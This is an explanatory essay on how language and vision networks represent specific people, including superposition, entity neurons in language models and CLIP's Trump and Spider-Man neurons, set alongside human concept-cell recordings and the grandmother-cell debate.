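# How neural networks represent specific individuals, and whether those representations can be edited

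## What it means for a network to represent one person

An artificial neural network is a large calculation governed by numerical settings called weights, which it learns from examples. Networks trained on enough text or pictures can recognise particular people. Given a name, a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) can often supply the person's birthplace, profession or spouse, and some vision networks can pick out an individual face. Because nobody entered these facts in a table, it is not obvious where in the network they are stored, or what would count as finding one. This matters to people who want a false statement about them corrected, or everything about them removed, because retraining a large model for each request would cost far too much. Neuroscientists have debated a similar question since the 1960s, which is whether single brain cells can represent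 single people.

### From a name to the next word

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models recall facts about people, using test prompts such as "The spouse of Barack Obama is named", which should be continued with "Michelle". A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J). A name as common as Obama's may need only one token per word, but rarer names are split into smaller pieces. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. For many people, then, no single token stands for the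 person, and the network has to combine the pieces.

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at that token's position, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads add to the stream by moving information between positions. For example, a head at the position of "named" can give "Obama" a heavy weight and add a transformed copy of the vector there. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers also add to the stream, but they process each position separately.

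An MLP layer consists of neurons, and a neuron here is a simple device. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer's output as a sum over its neurons, which in slightly simplified notation is

MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …, where nᵢ = g(x · dᵢ).

The vector x is the residual stream at one position. The detector dᵢ is a fixed pattern, and the product x · dᵢ is large when x contains that pattern. The nonlinear function g typically lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. The result, nᵢ, is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies a second fixed vector, wᵢ, by nᵢ and adds the result to the stream. A neuron whose detector matched "this name is Barack Obama" could in principle add a vector that encodes his office, birthplace and marriage, or a marker that later layers use to retrieve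 those facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and if "Michelle" has the highest probability, the model's answer is "Michelle". Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split the score for "Michelle" into the direct contributions of individual heads and layers, if they set aside a normalisation step.

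Geva and colleagues found a typical sequence in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Early MLP layers first add attributes of the person to the representation at the last token of the name. The relation, here "spouse of", then reaches the final position, and attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute. They saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports the same order, with the relation first, across four architectures, though its factual prompts were about countries, not people.

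However, the vector at the last token of a name captures the person imperfectly. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether whole names can be regenerated from that vector. With the small model Phi-2, this worked 64% of the time without context and 93% with it. A name like Mandelbrot, which splits into Mand, el, bro and t, is much harder to recover from its final token than a one-token name like France.

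### One unit, a few, or many

If a network represents Obama at some stage of its processing, it could most simply do so with a local code, in which a unit responds to Obama and to nobody else. Neuroscientists call such a unit a grandmother cell.

Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students about an imaginary surgeon who finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is seen from any angle, in photographs or in caricature. The surgeon removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is and remembers his father, but he cannot say whom his father married. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints the story, which involves thousands of mother cells, although the phrase "grandmother cell" suggests only one. Gross's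 definition also allows that many interchangeable cells may respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two need not matter. The story also provides a good test, which is to destroy the cells, ask about a marriage, and check that other memories survive.

Unknown to Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea in 1967. Konorski's "gnostic units" respond to complex things such as faces, hands or places, and cluster in areas of the cortex. Gross regards them as virtually identical to grandmother cells. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, disagrees because more than one mechanism can produce a localized response to a kind of object. She adds that users of the term "grandmother cell" never settled whether it meant a cell for my grandmother or for any grandmother. This ambiguity is a serious problem for questions about individuals,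 because finding a cell that responds to faces in general is not evidence that any cell represents a particular person's face.

A distributed code is the other extreme. Gross describes cells that each respond somewhat differently, one to wrinkles, one to white hair, another to several old women, so that only the whole pattern of activity identifies a particular grandmother. A sparse code is between the two extremes, with a small set of units representing each person. Horace Barlow proposed something like this in 1972. He called the cells "cardinal" cells, in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell William James had imagined earlier, because there are more cardinals than popes. Concept cells in the human brain, which respond to one person across different pictures and the written name, have revived the debate. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and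 Kamiński, 2021) distinguishes them from grandmother cells because they respond to meaning rather than visual likeness.

A network with 100 on-off units can represent 100 people in a strictly local code, where each unit stands for one person. If each person instead gets a different set of five units, it can represent about 75 million people, and if any pattern is allowed, about 10³⁰. But in a full five-unit code, each unit helps represent about 3.8 million people, so altering a unit to change one person would disturb all the others who share it. If two people were mentioned together, their patterns would also blend and could be hard to separate.

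Brain damage provides only limited evidence for deciding between these codes. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports that no patient is known to have lost recognition of just one very familiar object, and treats this as evidence against such cells having any causal role. The argument has some force against a single irreplaceable cell but much less against Lettvin's version, since a stroke does not destroy 18,000 scattered neurons and spare their neighbours. In an artificial network, researchers can remove chosen units and leave the rest intact, as the imaginary surgeon did with neurons.

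### Three people in two dimensions

Whether a representation looks local or distributed depends partly on how one examines it. A language model has to handle far more people, places and topics than it has neurons in a layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how small networks can handle a similar shortage. In its account, a feature, meaning some property of the input, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and a network can hold more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

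*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with three features in two dimensions. If the features are mentions of Obama, Angela Merkel and Pietro Mennea, their directions can be set 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Obama, (−0.5, 0.87) for Merkel and (−0.5, −0.87) for Mennea. The network stores a mention by adding that person's direction to a vector. To read a person back, it multiplies the stored vector by that person's direction entry by entry, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

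| Mentioned | Stored vector | Obama | Merkel | Mennea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Obama and Merkel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a network stores three people as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, it can recover any one of them perfectly when that person appears alone. Two together are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out, as if no one had been mentioned. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning seldom present. Mentions of a particular person are about as sparse as features get, since most tokens, as Elhage and colleagues remark, don't refer to Martin Luther King. They trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions, and when all five were common, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of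 the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to real language models.

If the two coordinates in the table are two neurons, the first takes the value 1 for Obama and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to everybody. Neither neuron is specific to Obama, and a researcher who examined them one by one would report a distributed code. But Obama does have his own direction, and a single number along it measures his presence. The same thing can happen without superposition. If two people have one neuron each and we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both people, with a strength of about 0.71. No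 information is lost, because rotating back restores one neuron per person.

The coordinate axes of the residual stream are largely just one choice among many. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate this space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get an identical model, so there is no reason to expect a coordinate for Obama there. Inside an MLP layer, the function g acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it. It is therefore sensible to look for one person's neuron in an MLP layer, but if none is found, the person may still be represented by a direction.

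### Three claims about location

"The model's knowledge of Obama's marriage is localized" can mean at least three things, which people often confuse when they argue about it. Representational localization means that someone can read the knowledge from a small part of the model. Causal localization means that intervening on a small part changes how the model uses that knowledge. Editable localization means that rewriting a small region of the weights changes the knowledge, ideally without affecting unrelated answers. All three claims need to specify the unit used to measure size, because a part made up of only a few directions may involve many neurons.

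Information about a person can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output. For example, a classifier might recover "Michelle" from the activations just after Obama's name. If the attention heads that produce the model's answer about his wife draw on some other position, overwriting those activations would not change the answer. *Slot Machines* (2026) documents a closely related case. When a story introduces one character after another, a token can carry information about both the current character and the previous one. A simple readout recovers either, but the tested model used only the information about the current character to answer direct factual questions.

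A neuron can affect a model's answer about a person without encoding the answer itself. Yona and colleagues found a neuron in an early layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B whose suppression cut a recall score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 but left the score for Donald Trump at 0.996. Such entity cells clearly matter to the answer about Obama's spouse, but a neuron's activation is a single number, which may indicate that the text concerns Obama but cannot by itself specify whom he married. The result also doesn't show that the fact of his marriage can be edited at that neuron. The team changed activations temporarily and did not change the weights. Since the neuron affects recall of Obama in general, a permanent change to it could well disturb the model's recall of his birthplace along with his marriage.

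An edit can also succeed in a part of the network that doesn't specifically store the fact. Someone could adjust a late layer so that "Obama" together with "spouse" yields a different name, overriding whatever the earlier layers supplied. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, suggest that weight edits work by altering a step the fact must pass through, which need not be where the model stores it. In two models of about eight billion parameters, they found that most facts had at least one backup set of layers that could also produce the right answer.

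### What different experiments can support

Recording from units in a brain or a model shows which of the tested stimuli they respond to. A cell that responds to only one of 200 people tested might also respond to someone who wasn't tested. Classifiers that read a person's identity from many units at once can show that the information is present, but their failures are hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two features share one dimension, stored as +1 and −1. If each is present 1% of the time, the best linear readout explains only half of the variation in either one, while a readout that discards negative values explains about 99%.

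Researchers who train small networks on artificial data have the advantage of knowing the right answer in advance. Their experiments can show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions produce it, as with the pentagon. They don't by themselves show whether a model trained on ordinary text uses the same mechanism.

Interventions come closest to Lettvin's surgery, and a selective effect with good controls is strong evidence that a unit matters under the conditions tested. But a null result may only mean that another part of the network compensated, and a large effect may partly reflect an unnatural activation. The drop to 0.12, for example, came from multiplying the neuron's activation by −3, a larger change than setting it to zero. Rewriting weights tests whether a change is possible at a given site. Even after a successful edit, the original fact may survive elsewhere in the weights,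 and a model that names a new spouse for Obama on one prompt may still give the old one when the question is worded differently.

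## Recordings from single neurons in people

Almost everything known about neurons that respond to one particular person comes from patients with epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons can treat some of them by removing the part of the brain where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate that part clearly enough, surgeons insert thin depth electrodes into the brain and leave them there for days or weeks while they wait for seizures. Many of these electrodes go into the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming new memories. Patients can volunteer for experiments while the electrodes are in place.

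### How the recordings work

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes depth electrodes that each carry a bundle of eight recording wires. The wires, each 40 micrometres thick, extend a few millimetres beyond the electrode's tip and pick up electrical spikes from nearby neurons. Doctors decide where to place the electrodes on medical grounds alone, so researchers can record only from neurons that happen to be near the wires.

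One wire usually picks up several neurons at once. Software can separate them by the slightly different shapes of their spikes, a step called spike sorting. In one 16-minute recording, a single wire in the hippocampus registered 17,439 spikes, which the software split into five groups. One group, with 4% of the spikes, came from a neuron that responded strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, with only 1%, came from a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal, and that response was not visible in the unsorted recording. When the software can't separate the neurons, researchers treat the mixture as one "multi-unit". A multi-unit that responds to two people may contain one neuron for each.

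The researchers also have to guess which pictures to show. In a screening session, usually in the morning, the patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, six times each. The team works out which pictures made a neuron fire and returns within hours with new pictures of the same people and things. The choice of pictures affects the results, since pictures of relatives, the patients themselves and researchers they have met are the most likely to produce a response, followed by pictures of celebrities and then strangers.

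### The Aniston, Berry and Winfrey neurons

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used this procedure with eight patients. They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were multi-units. A unit counted as responding to a picture if, between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared, it fired at least two spikes and its firing exceeded its baseline by five standard deviations. 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average these units responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

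One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session, including those of her with Brad Pitt. It fired about five spikes for a picture of her alone and was otherwise almost silent. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of someone else in the costume. In a third patient, who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, a group of nearby neurons recorded together responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera".

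The team measured invariance as the probability that a unit responded more strongly to a random picture of one person than to a random picture of anything else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A unit counted as invariant if its score was higher than those for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 responsive units met this test, 38 of them for a particular person, and the median score was 0.94. Only eight of the 132 responded to both pictures of an individual and that person's written name, but to no other name, although the team left names out of three of the 21 sessions.

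Quian Quiroga and three colleagues added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients, who saw three pictures of each person or thing and read and heard its name. A hippocampal neuron responded to Oprah Winfrey in all five forms and, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that another responded to the footballer Diego Maradona, even in a picture where the patient recognised him without seeing his face. Five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had met a day or two earlier.

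Goldberg is one of several cases in which the second person a neuron responded to was connected to the first. Kubska and Kamiński note that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A neuron for Luke Skywalker responded to Yoda, and one recorded four weeks before the British royal wedding of 2011 responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton. In *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018) studied neurons that responded to several stimuli and found that in most cases the stimuli were associated. In the 2005 data, eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object. But six of those eight were multi-units, so the best evidence that one neuron can respond to two people came from only two units.

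### How many neurons serve one person

If only one neuron in the brain responded to Aniston, researchers would almost certainly never find it. They record about 42 units per session out of roughly a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes, so the chance of including any particular neuron is about one in 24 million. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this reasoning in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* to estimate how many neurons respond to each person or thing.

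The quantity they estimated is the sparseness, a, which is the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make a given neuron respond. If there are U such things and the neuron responds to only one, a is 1/U. In a fully distributed code, a would be about one half. They assumed that a neuron either responds to a picture or doesn't, that responses are independent, and that every neuron has the same a. Suppose a neuron sees n pictures and responds to k of them. If all values of a were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

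p(a | k) = (n + 1) · C(n, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. One response to 100 pictures gives a curve that peaks at 1%. No responses at all gives a curve that is highest at zero but still has a mean of about 1%, because 100 pictures are too few to reveal how rare the neuron's responses really are.

Many silent neurons together are more informative than one, so Waydo and colleagues combined, for each session, the number of units that responded with the number of pictures that produced a response. They had 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, and the average session used 88 pictures. The distribution for *a* peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%, with a 95% probability that *a* was below 1.4%. When they lowered the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three, the mean rose to 1.2%.

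With a billion neurons, about 5 million would respond to a typical person or thing at a sparseness of 0.54%, and a little over 2 million at 0.23%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 distinct objects, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them at 0.54%.

The model can be checked against the recording sessions. If a is 0.54%, a neuron's chance of responding to at least one of 88 pictures is 1 − (1 − 0.0054)⁸⁸, or 38%, so about 16 of the 42 units should respond. By a similar calculation, about 18 pictures should produce a response. An average of 16 pictures did, but only 8 units responded. Waydo and colleagues thought their model agreed very well with the data, mainly because it roughly predicted how often two units would respond to the same picture. But since only half the expected number of units responded, neurons probably differ a lot in selectivity, which a single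 value of a can't represent. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, reached a compatible conclusion from the 2005 recordings. They showed that a code made of grandmother cells can be efficient, but that other cells with a distributed code must accompany it.

In Lettvin's story, thousands of cells respond to only one person. If each neuron likewise responded to exactly one of 20,000 things, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures would produce about 0.2 responses on average, not 16 or more. Cells that tracked only a few hundred things at a time could produce that many. Waydo and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since some of these neurons may signal that something is recent or familiar. The neuron that responded to the royal couple shortly before their wedding would be consistent with this explanation.

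Neurons that never fire are a bigger problem for the estimate. In the rat hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode, but researchers recording from people typically identify only one to five per electrode. The missing neurons might never fire at all, or they might respond only to something that wasn't pictured. If three of every 130 neurons are identifiable and the rest stay silent throughout, the average sparseness falls from 0.54% to about 0.01%. Roughly 125,000 neurons would then respond to each person, and each neuron would respond to one to four things, which is much closer to a grandmother cell. Using familiar pictures also biases the estimate upward, so Waydo and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound. In their 2014 review, Rey and colleagues credit Waydo's team with an estimate of fewer than a million neurons per concept, which is lower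 than either published figure and would require a sparseness below 0.1%.

Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, concluded that the recorded neurons are unlikely to be grandmother cells. One intuitive reason is that if half an hour with 100 pictures is enough to find something that makes a neuron fire, other things would probably make it fire too.

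Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, disagrees, citing the Winfrey neuron as evidence that the brain does use grandmother cells. But his definition also includes neurons that respond to whole categories, such as animals or houses, so a neuron for the cast of *Friends* would qualify too. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, objects that critics attack a theory nobody held, since its supporters only proposed dedicated neurons for familiar things. Some of this dispute is about what counts as a grandmother cell. The recordings effectively rule out a single neuron per person. They also make it unlikely that most responsive neurons are exclusive to one person, but they can't rule out that some are.

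### Names, comparisons and stories

A neuron that responds to many pictures of Aniston could be responding to her appearance or to the thought of her. Several results support the second explanation. Rey and colleagues describe experiments that flashed pictures so briefly that patients sometimes failed to recognise them. The neurons fired only when the patient recognised the person, even when the picture and its duration were the same. Patients can also activate the neurons by thinking. Roy describes an experiment in which patients saw two overlapping pictures, for example of Aniston and the actor James Brolin, and tried to make one of them clearer by concentrating on it. A computer adjusted the mixture according to the firing of four neurons, and patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials.

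Written names are the most convenient test because they look nothing like faces. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown in the evening or the following morning, and 86 of the 314 also responded to the corresponding written name. The share that also responded to the name was 43% in the amygdala and 32% in the hippocampus, but only 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area that passes information to the hippocampus. In the 2009 recordings, responses across pictures, text and sound also became more common at later stages of the pathway.

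Three studies give quite different impressions of how common concept cells are:

| Study | Units recorded | Selective or responsive units | Also responded to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | 993 | 132 | 8 (6%) |
| Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) | 2,512 | 128 | 61 (48%) |
| Niediek and colleagues | 1,415 | 314 | 86 (27%) |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Bausch's team, in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, tested each neuron with only four pictures and presented the name inside a question. Niediek's team based each evening's test on up to 12 pictures that had already produced responses, and excluded 25 units that responded to more than one. A neuron that is selective among four or 12 pictures may well respond to other things, so these counts are better evidence of invariance than of selectivity.

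Bausch and colleagues studied what concept cells do when someone relates one thing to another. Their 12 patients read a question such as "Bigger?", saw two pictures in turn, and chose the one that answered it. One neuron responded to a tie but not to a strawberry. If the tie came first and the patient had to compare the two, the neuron also fired during the picture of the strawberry, about 400 milliseconds later than it would have fired for the tie. It didn't do so when the patient only had to count red crosses between the pictures, or had to compare both pictures with some third thing. Thirty-three of the 61 concept cells behaved like this. Across the concept cells, the effect appeared for questions about meaning but not reliably when patients judged which picture was brighter.

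So a neuron can fire while a patient looks at a picture of something the neuron doesn't represent, which could also explain why some neurons respond to a second person. A neuron that represents only Winfrey might fire at a picture of Goldberg because the picture makes the patient think of Winfrey. A delayed response to Goldberg would favour that explanation, whereas equally fast responses to both women would suggest that the neuron represents something they share. Rey, De Falco and colleagues found that in most of their neurons that responded to several associated stimuli, the responses did not measurably differ, which makes it less likely that such responses generally come from one person reminding the patient of another.

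If concept cells respond to the thought of a person, their response might also depend on what that person is doing. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal neurons often change their firing when the surroundings or the task change. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested for this effect in nine patients. For each of two familiar people, the patients learned two short stories that differed in time, place and action. In one, the narrator met Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and Chan admired his shirt. The patients then retold the stories, and the team repeated the whole procedure 10 to 15 times. In five of the 21 sessions, the shared element was a place instead of a person.

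Of the 33 units that responded to one of the two people or places while patients were learning, only one responded differently to the two stories. Of the 22 that the team could also examine during recall, none responded differently to the stories. Among 704 initially unresponsive units, none came to respond to only one story during learning. The team also trained a decoder on all the units together. During learning, it identified the person or place correctly 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

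Thirty-three units is a small sample, and a true rate of one context-dependent neuron in ten would still be compatible with the result. The patients also saw the same picture of each person in both stories while learning them. That can't explain the results during recall, when the patients retold the stories without seeing the person's picture. However, six of the 22 units no longer distinguished clearly between the two people or places during recall. Rey and colleagues suggest that the human brain stores a particular meeting by activating the cells for the person together with the cells for the place, without special cells for the combination.

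Niediek's team had patients learn a picture story in the evening and found that the neurons for its characters and objects became active together during slow-wave sleep. The neurons didn't fire in the order of the story. They had responded to the same pictures and names before the patients heard the story.

### One person or similar faces

Runnan Cao, Shuo Wang and colleagues have proposed that at least some of these neurons respond to faces that look alike rather than to a particular person. They used an artificial network trained to recognise faces to place each picture in a space where similar-looking faces lie close together. They found neurons that responded to several people whose faces occupied the same region of this space. The region predicted how a neuron would respond to new faces, whether or not the patient knew the person. Such a neuron would respond to many different pictures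 of Aniston because they all fall in its region, and it would also respond to a stranger who looked like her. Units in artificial face networks can behave similarly.

Visual similarity could explain some of the famous examples. Aniston and Kudrow acted together, but they also look somewhat alike. The patient who took the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House presumably did so because the buildings look similar, so we can't tell from the pictures alone whether the multi-unit was responding to the shape or to the mistaken belief. But Yoda looks nothing like Luke Skywalker, and similarity between faces also can't explain responses to written and spoken names, or to Maradona with his face hidden.

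The two accounts predict different responses from the same neuron. A neuron that responds to a region of face space should fire for lookalikes the patient has never seen, but not for names or dissimilar associates, while a neuron that responds to the person should do the opposite. A neuron tuned to visual features should also respond more strongly to some pictures of a person than to others. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented three pictures of each person, along with the person's written and spoken name, 30 times each. One hippocampal unit responded to Jackie Chan in all five forms, with its firing rate rising on average from about 4 to 14 spikes per second. In earlier work, researchers could usually decode from these neurons who was in a picture, but not which picture of that person it was.

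Both kinds of neuron probably exist. In the sleep study, 228 of the 314 selective units didn't respond to the written name, and the recordings don't show how many of those responded to appearance. The other 86 did respond to the name and are much harder to explain by similarity. The two kinds can easily look the same in a study that shows only faces.

### New associations and brain damage

Concept cells can quickly change what they respond to. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) found neurons that responded to a picture of a person or a place. They then taught patients to associate each person with an unrelated place, using composite pictures that showed the person there. Within a few trials, many of the neurons also began to respond to the other half of the pair when it was shown alone, but not to other pictures.

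A neuron that responds to one person can therefore come to respond to a landmark as well within a single session. Visual similarity can't account for this, because a face and a building don't look alike. The number of things a neuron represents can also change, so the estimate of 50 to 150 may include associations the neuron picked up recently and will later lose. The result is compatible with the finding that neurons responded equally to both stories about a person. Ison and colleagues tested whether a neuron gains a response to a second thing, while the story experiment tested whether its response to the original person changes. A neuron could easily gain a new response without changing its original one.

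Recordings can't show what would happen if a person lost the cells for one individual, and a stroke or injury is too imprecise to remove only those cells. People with prosopagnosia, which usually follows damage to visual areas further back in the brain, have trouble recognising faces in general, though they may still know a friend by voice. Neighbouring concept cells tend to respond to unrelated things. For example, a single wire picked up cells for both Putin and the Taj Mahal. Damage to half of the region would therefore probably spare about half of the cells for each person.

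In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events, but he could still recognise photographs of people who had been famous before the operation. The brain must therefore keep enough information elsewhere to recognise long-familiar people without most of its concept cells. Rey and colleagues report that patients with damage in this region have trouble giving detailed accounts of past experiences, and argue that concept cells mainly serve memory for events. If they are right, a patient who lost every Aniston cell in the hippocampus might still recognise Aniston but be unable to remember having seen her picture that morning.

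## Units in vision networks that respond to one person

In a session with an epilepsy patient, researchers can test a few dozen neurons with about 100 pictures. In an artificial vision network, they can measure every unit, show the network as many pictures as they like, and then switch units off. They also know what task the network was trained on, which strongly affects how its units respond to people.

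### Two ways to learn who someone is

Face recognisers learn to tell people apart by appearance alone. In *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) studied a 101-layer face recogniser trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people. During training, such a network ends in a layer with one output unit per person, and the weights change until the right unit tends to have the highest value. These output units are grandmother cells in a strict sense, but only because the designers assigned each one to a person. After training, the designers remove the output layer and keep the one before it, which in this network has 512 units whose activations together describe a face. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system measures the angle between their descriptions, so it can also compare people who were not in the training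 data.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. It has a vision network and a text network, and each turns its input into a vector. Training moves a picture's vector towards the vector for its own caption and away from those for other captions. Captions often name the people in a picture, so CLIP can learn to recognise individuals without being given a list of them. For example, it is hard to match a photograph of a politician at a microphone with the right caption without recognising the politician.

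These goals favour different kinds of unit. A face recogniser never has to process written names, so its training doesn't encourage units that respond to both a person's photograph and their name. CLIP's training does, because a photograph, a cartoon and a poster bearing someone's name may all have similar captions. Training on captions also makes CLIP's units less specific to one person. A president and vice-president appear in many of the same captions, so a unit that responds to both can be useful, whereas a face recogniser must distinguish their faces.

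### Person neurons in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision network, near its output. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it most. They also used feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an artificial image to make a neuron more active, and tested which English words activated the neuron by showing it images of the written words. When they say a neuron responds to a name, they mean it responds to an image of the written name, and CLIP's text network is not involved.

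One neuron responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". A face-detecting neuron in an older vision network, Inception v1, responded to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawn faces or to text. Like the human neuron for Halle Berry, the Spider-Man neuron responds across photographs, drawings and text, but it is less selective. It also responded to real spiders, while the Berry neuron did not respond to other people in the Catwoman costume.

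The team studied a neuron for Donald Trump in more detail. The pictures that activate a neuron most can give a misleading impression of it, so the team took about 650 pictures from across its range of activation. Someone who couldn't see the activations then sorted the pictures into categories. Among pictures that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. The neuron responded strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to his political symbols, such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Pictures of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly. Photographs of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags lowered its activation to at least four standard deviations below zero, measured before the step that turns negative values into zero.

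Sorting pictures by activation shows that the neuron's strong responses are nearly always to Trump. It doesn't show how often pictures of Trump produce a strong response, because any that didn't would be lost among the vast number of pictures with activations near zero. The team therefore also searched the web for pictures of particular people giving speeches at a microphone and compared the neuron's typical response to each person. The neuron generally responded more strongly to people one would associate more closely with Trump.

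The Trump neuron's response to Pence is probably more than noise. Most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues found that combinations of neurons represent them, and that the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. They found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but one for the series *Friends* responded to her. That neuron would have looked like an Aniston neuron if a researcher had tested it only with pictures of Aniston and of people unconnected with the series. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, and are wary of calling them grandmother or concept neurons. Because people share neurons, it would also be difficult to edit the representation of only one person, since suppressing the Trump neuron could well affect how the model represents Pence.

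Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The other people with neurons varied from model to model, though people who appeared often in the data or provoked strong reactions seemed more likely to have one. The data dated from 2019, and the team suspected that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. They found similar features in an earlier version of the model that learned to write captions instead of matching them to images, so learning from captions probably matters more than the particular training method.

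These results are correlations in neurons that the team selected because they were interesting. A sample of 50 neurons gives a better idea of the whole layer. The team could interpret 38 of them, nine responded to several unrelated things, and three made no sense. However, the sample covered all subjects, from colours to holidays, not just people. The recordings also don't show that CLIP uses the Trump neuron when it matches a picture with the name "Donald Trump". In a causal check that did not cover people's names, the team artificially activated emotion neurons on a blank picture and confirmed that the score for the corresponding emotion word rose.

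Because CLIP can read, text in a picture can also override what the picture shows. For a photograph of a Chihuahua, the model gave "Chihuahua" the highest probability of any category, 17.5%. After the team wrote "pizza" across the photograph eight times, the model gave "pizza" 83.7%. A name tag might interfere with recognizing a face in the same way. A patient who reads "Halle Berry", by contrast, knows that it is a name and not a face.

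CLIP can recognise people who probably have no neuron of their own. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues gave CLIP models several photographs of one person and many possible names. If a model recognised the person, they inferred that its training data had included pictures of that person. The method identified people in the training data with very high accuracy. It requires no knowledge of the model's internal units, so it can show that a model associates a face with a name, but not where in the network that association is stored.

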